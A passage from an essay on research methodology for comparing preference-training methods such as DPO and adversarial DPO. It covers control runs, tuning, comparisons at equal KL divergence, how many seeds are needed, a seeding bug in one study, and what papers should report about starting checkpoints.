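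A fixed set written by the clean checkpoint could therefore put the toxic one at a disadvantage. To avoid this, researchers could have each checkpoint write an equal share of the pairs and train every model on the whole set. They could also repeat the main runs with each checkpoint's own pairs. Training on the shared set measures the effect of the weights and reference, and the repeated runs show how much the data adds.

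The order of the pairs can matter too. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, which had generated new responses throughout training, and trained another model on them from the same checkpoint. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the model did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, except on one of the four tasks.

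### Controls for the fine-tuning data

Preference training gives a model more practice on good responses as well as teaching it to avoid bad ones. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the chosen responses, for the same number of steps and with no preference loss, measures the effect of that extra practice. Tang and colleagues included this kind of fine-tuning in their study, and it did well enough on conversations from Chatbot Arena that they suggest fine-tuning on the winning responses might be sufficient. However, this control uses only half of the responses and may need a different learning rate.

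For adversarial DPO, the DPO baseline should also receive the toxic replies, which it can use as rejected responses in additional pairs with the chosen replies. If adversarial DPO still does better, the extra data can't be the whole explanation. But its loss would still differ from DPO's by putting both comparisons inside one σ and using the toxic reference model for the second. Running adversarial DPO with the ordinary reference model in both comparisons would separate the effects of these two differences.

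Another control is a starting checkpoint fine-tuned without the toxic dialogues. Kim and Lee's clean checkpoint is one, but it was also trained on less SFT data and on none of the conversations from BAD, the source of those dialogues. A better control would add 8,000 BAD conversations, each cut off at a safe reply before any unsafe one. Each would also get a neutral control token, so that both starting checkpoints are trained with control tokens. This "safe-chat" checkpoint would have the same amount and style of added data as the toxic one, but no toxic replies.

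Even this control can't remove what the model learned in pretraining, which probably included toxic text. It isolates only the effect of toxic fine-tuning.

### Tuning every combination

Settings that suit a method with one starting model can make it look bad with another. Across Gorbatovski and colleagues' six set-ups, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, and the best learning rate varied more than threefold. Each combination of method and starting model therefore needs its own search over β, learning rate and number of epochs, with a similar number of trials for every method.

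A larger search also gives a method more chances of a lucky result. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked for this by averaging each method's three best settings, and the gap between their two groups of methods remained on Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers should also choose settings using prompts that are not in the final test.

With Adversarial DPO, a setting that lowers toxicity may raise evasiveness, so a comparison needs a rule for balancing the two. One option is to pick the least evasive model whose toxicity rate is below 1%. Without a common rule, one method could seem less evasive just because its developers accepted more toxicity.

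Tuning each method separately makes the results harder to interpret, because the final runs differ in their settings as well as their losses. The runs compare the methods at their best, but they don't isolate the effect of the loss at any one setting.

### The missing experiment for adversarial DPO

The table lists the runs for a fuller test of adversarial DPO. Every run uses the same prompts, each with a chosen, a rejected and a toxic reply. The three starting models write equal shares of the ordinary replies, and a frozen copy of the toxic checkpoint writes all the toxic ones, using its control token. "Repeat" marks combinations that Kim and Lee have already tried with their own data.

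| Training | Clean start | Safe-chat start | Toxic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen replies only | New | New | New |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | Repeat | New | Repeat |
| DPO with toxic replies as extra rejected responses | New | New | New |
| Adversarial DPO | New | New | Repeat |
| DPO with a swapped reference | New (toxic reference) | – | New (clean reference) |

In runs that start from the clean or safe-chat model, the frozen toxic model also serves as adversarial DPO's second reference, through its stored log-probabilities for the chosen and toxic replies. The ordinary reference is still a copy of the model each run starts from.

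| Comparison | What the gap shows |
|---|---|
| DPO from the clean and toxic starts | The whole effect of the toxic fine-tuning stage |
| DPO from the clean and safe-chat starts | The effect of more conversations in BAD's style |
| DPO from the safe-chat and toxic starts | The effect of the toxic replies in SFT and their token |
| DPO with and without toxic replies, from the same start | What the toxic replies add as preference data |
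| Adversarial DPO and DPO with toxic replies, from the toxic start | What the new loss adds after toxic SFT |
| Adversarial DPO and DPO with toxic replies, from the clean start | What the new loss adds without toxic SFT |
| Adversarial DPO from the clean and toxic starts | How much the method depends on toxic SFT |
| DPO and SFT on chosen replies, from the same start | What a preference loss adds to further fine-tuning |
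| DPO from toxic weights with each reference | The effect of the reference |
| DPO with the toxic reference from each set of weights | The effect of the initial weights |

The four core runs train the clean and toxic starting models with each of two methods, adversarial DPO and DPO with toxic replies. Comparing them shows whether adversarial DPO's new loss helps and whether its advantage depends on starting from the toxic model.

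Starting DPO from the safe-chat model is the experiment with the most practical value. If the resulting model answers as readily as one trained with DPO from the toxic model, developers could get the same benefit without training a model to be toxic.

Researchers should also tune γ in Adversarial DPO for each start. The method's second term depends on how much more strongly the model favours the chosen reply over the toxic one than the toxic reference does. In the earlier invented example, this difference was 16, which gave the example a gradient weight of about 0.04 at γ = 0.2. A clean start would probably favour the chosen reply more strongly. If that raised the difference to 22, the weight would be only 0.012, and the method might seem to have no effect.

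One difference would remain, because the clean starting model would not have written the toxic replies itself. A weak result from that model could therefore support Kim and Lee's hypothesis about self-written toxic replies, rather than show that the model needs toxic SFT for some other reason. Researchers should also test the final models with the control token to see whether preference training removed the toxic behaviour or only hid it.

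### Comparing models at the same distance from the reference

A method can score higher because it moves the model further from the reference model. β is a poor guide to this distance because it works differently in different losses. Researchers can instead measure the KL divergence between each trained model and the reference, then compare the methods' scores at the same KL.

Tang and colleagues used this approach to compare online and offline IPO. Both versions began from the same 770-million-parameter SFT model and used the same loss. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. The online version generated new responses during training and used a preference model, trained on the same dataset, to label them.

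As KL increased, scores first rose and then fell in both versions. At the same KL, the online version generally scored higher on all four tasks, and its peak scores were also higher. The researchers varied the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs but used one setting for the online runs, so insufficient offline tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The result may not extend to other models, since the theoretical paper *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and language model cannot represent.

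The comparison works because both versions have the same reference model. When Tang and colleagues also trained larger models, they noted that KL values weren't comparable between sizes because each size had its own SFT model.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a clean start gives toxic replies 5% of the time and a toxic start 15%, and training changes only this rate. For a rate that moves from p to q, the KL divergence is:

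q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Reducing toxicity to 1% takes a KL of 0.025 from the clean starting model and 0.124 from the toxic one, about five times as much. At a KL of 0.025, the model trained from the clean start has a toxicity rate of 1%, while the one trained from the toxic start has a rate of 7.7%. The same KL from different starting models can therefore produce different changes in behaviour and different final toxicity rates.

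It is better to compare methods at equal KL within each starting model, and to compare final scores across starting models. Measuring both models' distance from a third model, such as the pretrained one, would give a common scale, but that distance would include the SFT stage and so would not show how far preference training had moved each model.

Comparing adversarial DPO with DPO at equal KL, both from the toxic start, would test whether adversarial DPO is less evasive only because it moves the model less. If DPO is no more evasive at the same KL, the new loss has no advantage on that measure. Even between models trained from the same start, KL is a limited measure, because it adds up over tokens, so longer replies can raise it, and it doesn't show which behaviour has changed.

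### How many seeds?

A random seed sets chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds can therefore give different scores even when the method and start are the same. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gap between two methods, the approximate number of seeds needed for each combination is:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²

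The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). With σ = 2 points and δ = 4 points, the result is 3.9, or about 4 seeds. An interaction is the difference between two gaps, so its variance is twice as large, and detecting a 4-point interaction takes about 8 seeds per combination.

Both numbers are slightly too low, because the formula treats σ as known, but researchers must estimate it from a few runs. With an ordinary t-test, power for the 4-point gap is about 65% with four seeds, 79% with five and 88% with six. For the interaction, power is about 78% with eight seeds and 83% with nine.

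A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. In three runs each with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li got scores from 48.9% to 53.2% for KTO and from 36.9% to 41.1% for SimPO. The standard deviation was about 2.2 points for both, but about 0.7 for DPO. Li also claims that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point difference between DPO variants. With the 2.3-point standard deviation Li reports for DPO in that experiment, the power is about 10% before correcting for the number of variants.

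The seeds must cover SFT as well as preference training. If researchers train one clean checkpoint and one toxic checkpoint, then run preference training many times from each, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from toxic SFT or from chance variation between the two SFT runs. Each seed should therefore produce a new set of starting checkpoints, and every method should use that same set.

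More seeds don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test prompts. The variance of the measured gap is roughly:

2σ²/n + τ²/k

Here k is the number of prompts and τ is the standard deviation of the method's effect across prompts. If τ were 30 points for the 772 prompts in Kim and Lee's BAD test, the standard error with four seeds would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 points. By the normal approximation, the power to detect a 4-point gap would fall from about 80% to 61%. Several prompts in BAD come from the same conversation, which would lower the power further.

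At Kim and Lee's training speed, running nine seeds per combination would take about 100 GPU-days for the four core combinations and about 360 for all 14, excluding tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days for their study, so the experiment needs a lot of compute but is feasible.

### Different seeds that gave the same model

Repeating an experiment with several seeds helps only if the seed affects training. In Li's SFT and offline preference runs, changing the seed almost never changed the result. The training code, OXRL, uses PyTorch's DistributedSampler to order the training examples, but it never passed the run's seed to the sampler, which therefore always used its default seed of 0. Nothing else in these runs was random. DPO on the 1.5B model, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

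Li found the fault after the main experiments, fixed it and retrained the 1.5B models. The three DPO runs then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. The order of the five methods stayed the same, but the original runs had not shown how much the scores could change.

In the comparison of 20 DPO variants, Li reports that 12 had identical final losses across all five seeds, yet lists some variation in accuracy for every variant. Li tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so identical models should have had identical scores. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Researchers can catch this kind of fault early by checking that two seeds produce different weights.

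### Mixing published and rerun baselines

Copying a baseline's score from another paper saves computing time, but that baseline may have been trained from a different starting model. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) proposes a loss that relies less on the reference model when that model ranks a preference pair badly. Jang retrained the DPO and SimPO baselines but used Meng and colleagues' published AlpacaEval 2 scores wherever those were higher. The ORPO and KTO scores all come from Meng and colleagues.

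Taking the higher score protects the comparison from a badly trained baseline and reduces MIPO's lead. But the published models were also trained with another team's code and settings. The main text doesn't name the SFT checkpoint behind MIPO's Mistral results, so readers can't tell whether it matches the one Meng and colleagues used.

Jang claims that MIPO, starting from Mistral, improves on DPO by 54.24%. MIPO scored 22.0, so DPO must have scored about 14.3, presumably in Jang's own run. The results table instead lists the published DPO score of 15.1, which would make the improvement 46%. The two DPO scores differ by 0.8 points, while MIPO leads SimPO's published score by only 0.6. A difference between the two teams' set-ups could therefore account for MIPO's whole lead over SimPO.

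It is safer to rerun every baseline from the same checkpoint and list published scores in a separate column. A large gap between the two columns would suggest a problem with the rerun or a difference in starting checkpoints.

### What to report about the starting checkpoint

A paper that compares preference methods should report:

- the exact version of each starting checkpoint and the pretrained model behind it
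- every later training stage, with its datasets, number of examples and epochs, and any control tokens
- the checkpoint's own score on every test, measured in the same way as the final models
- the share of preference pairs for which the checkpoint favours the rejected response
- the model that supplied the reference, if it differs from the starting checkpoint
- the models that wrote the preference pairs and the people or models that labelled them
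- the settings the researchers tried for each method from each start, and how they chose among them
- the score for each seed, and whether the seeds changed the SFT stage too
- the source of any copied score, with the checkpoint behind it
- where to download the checkpoint, so that other teams can run the missing combinations
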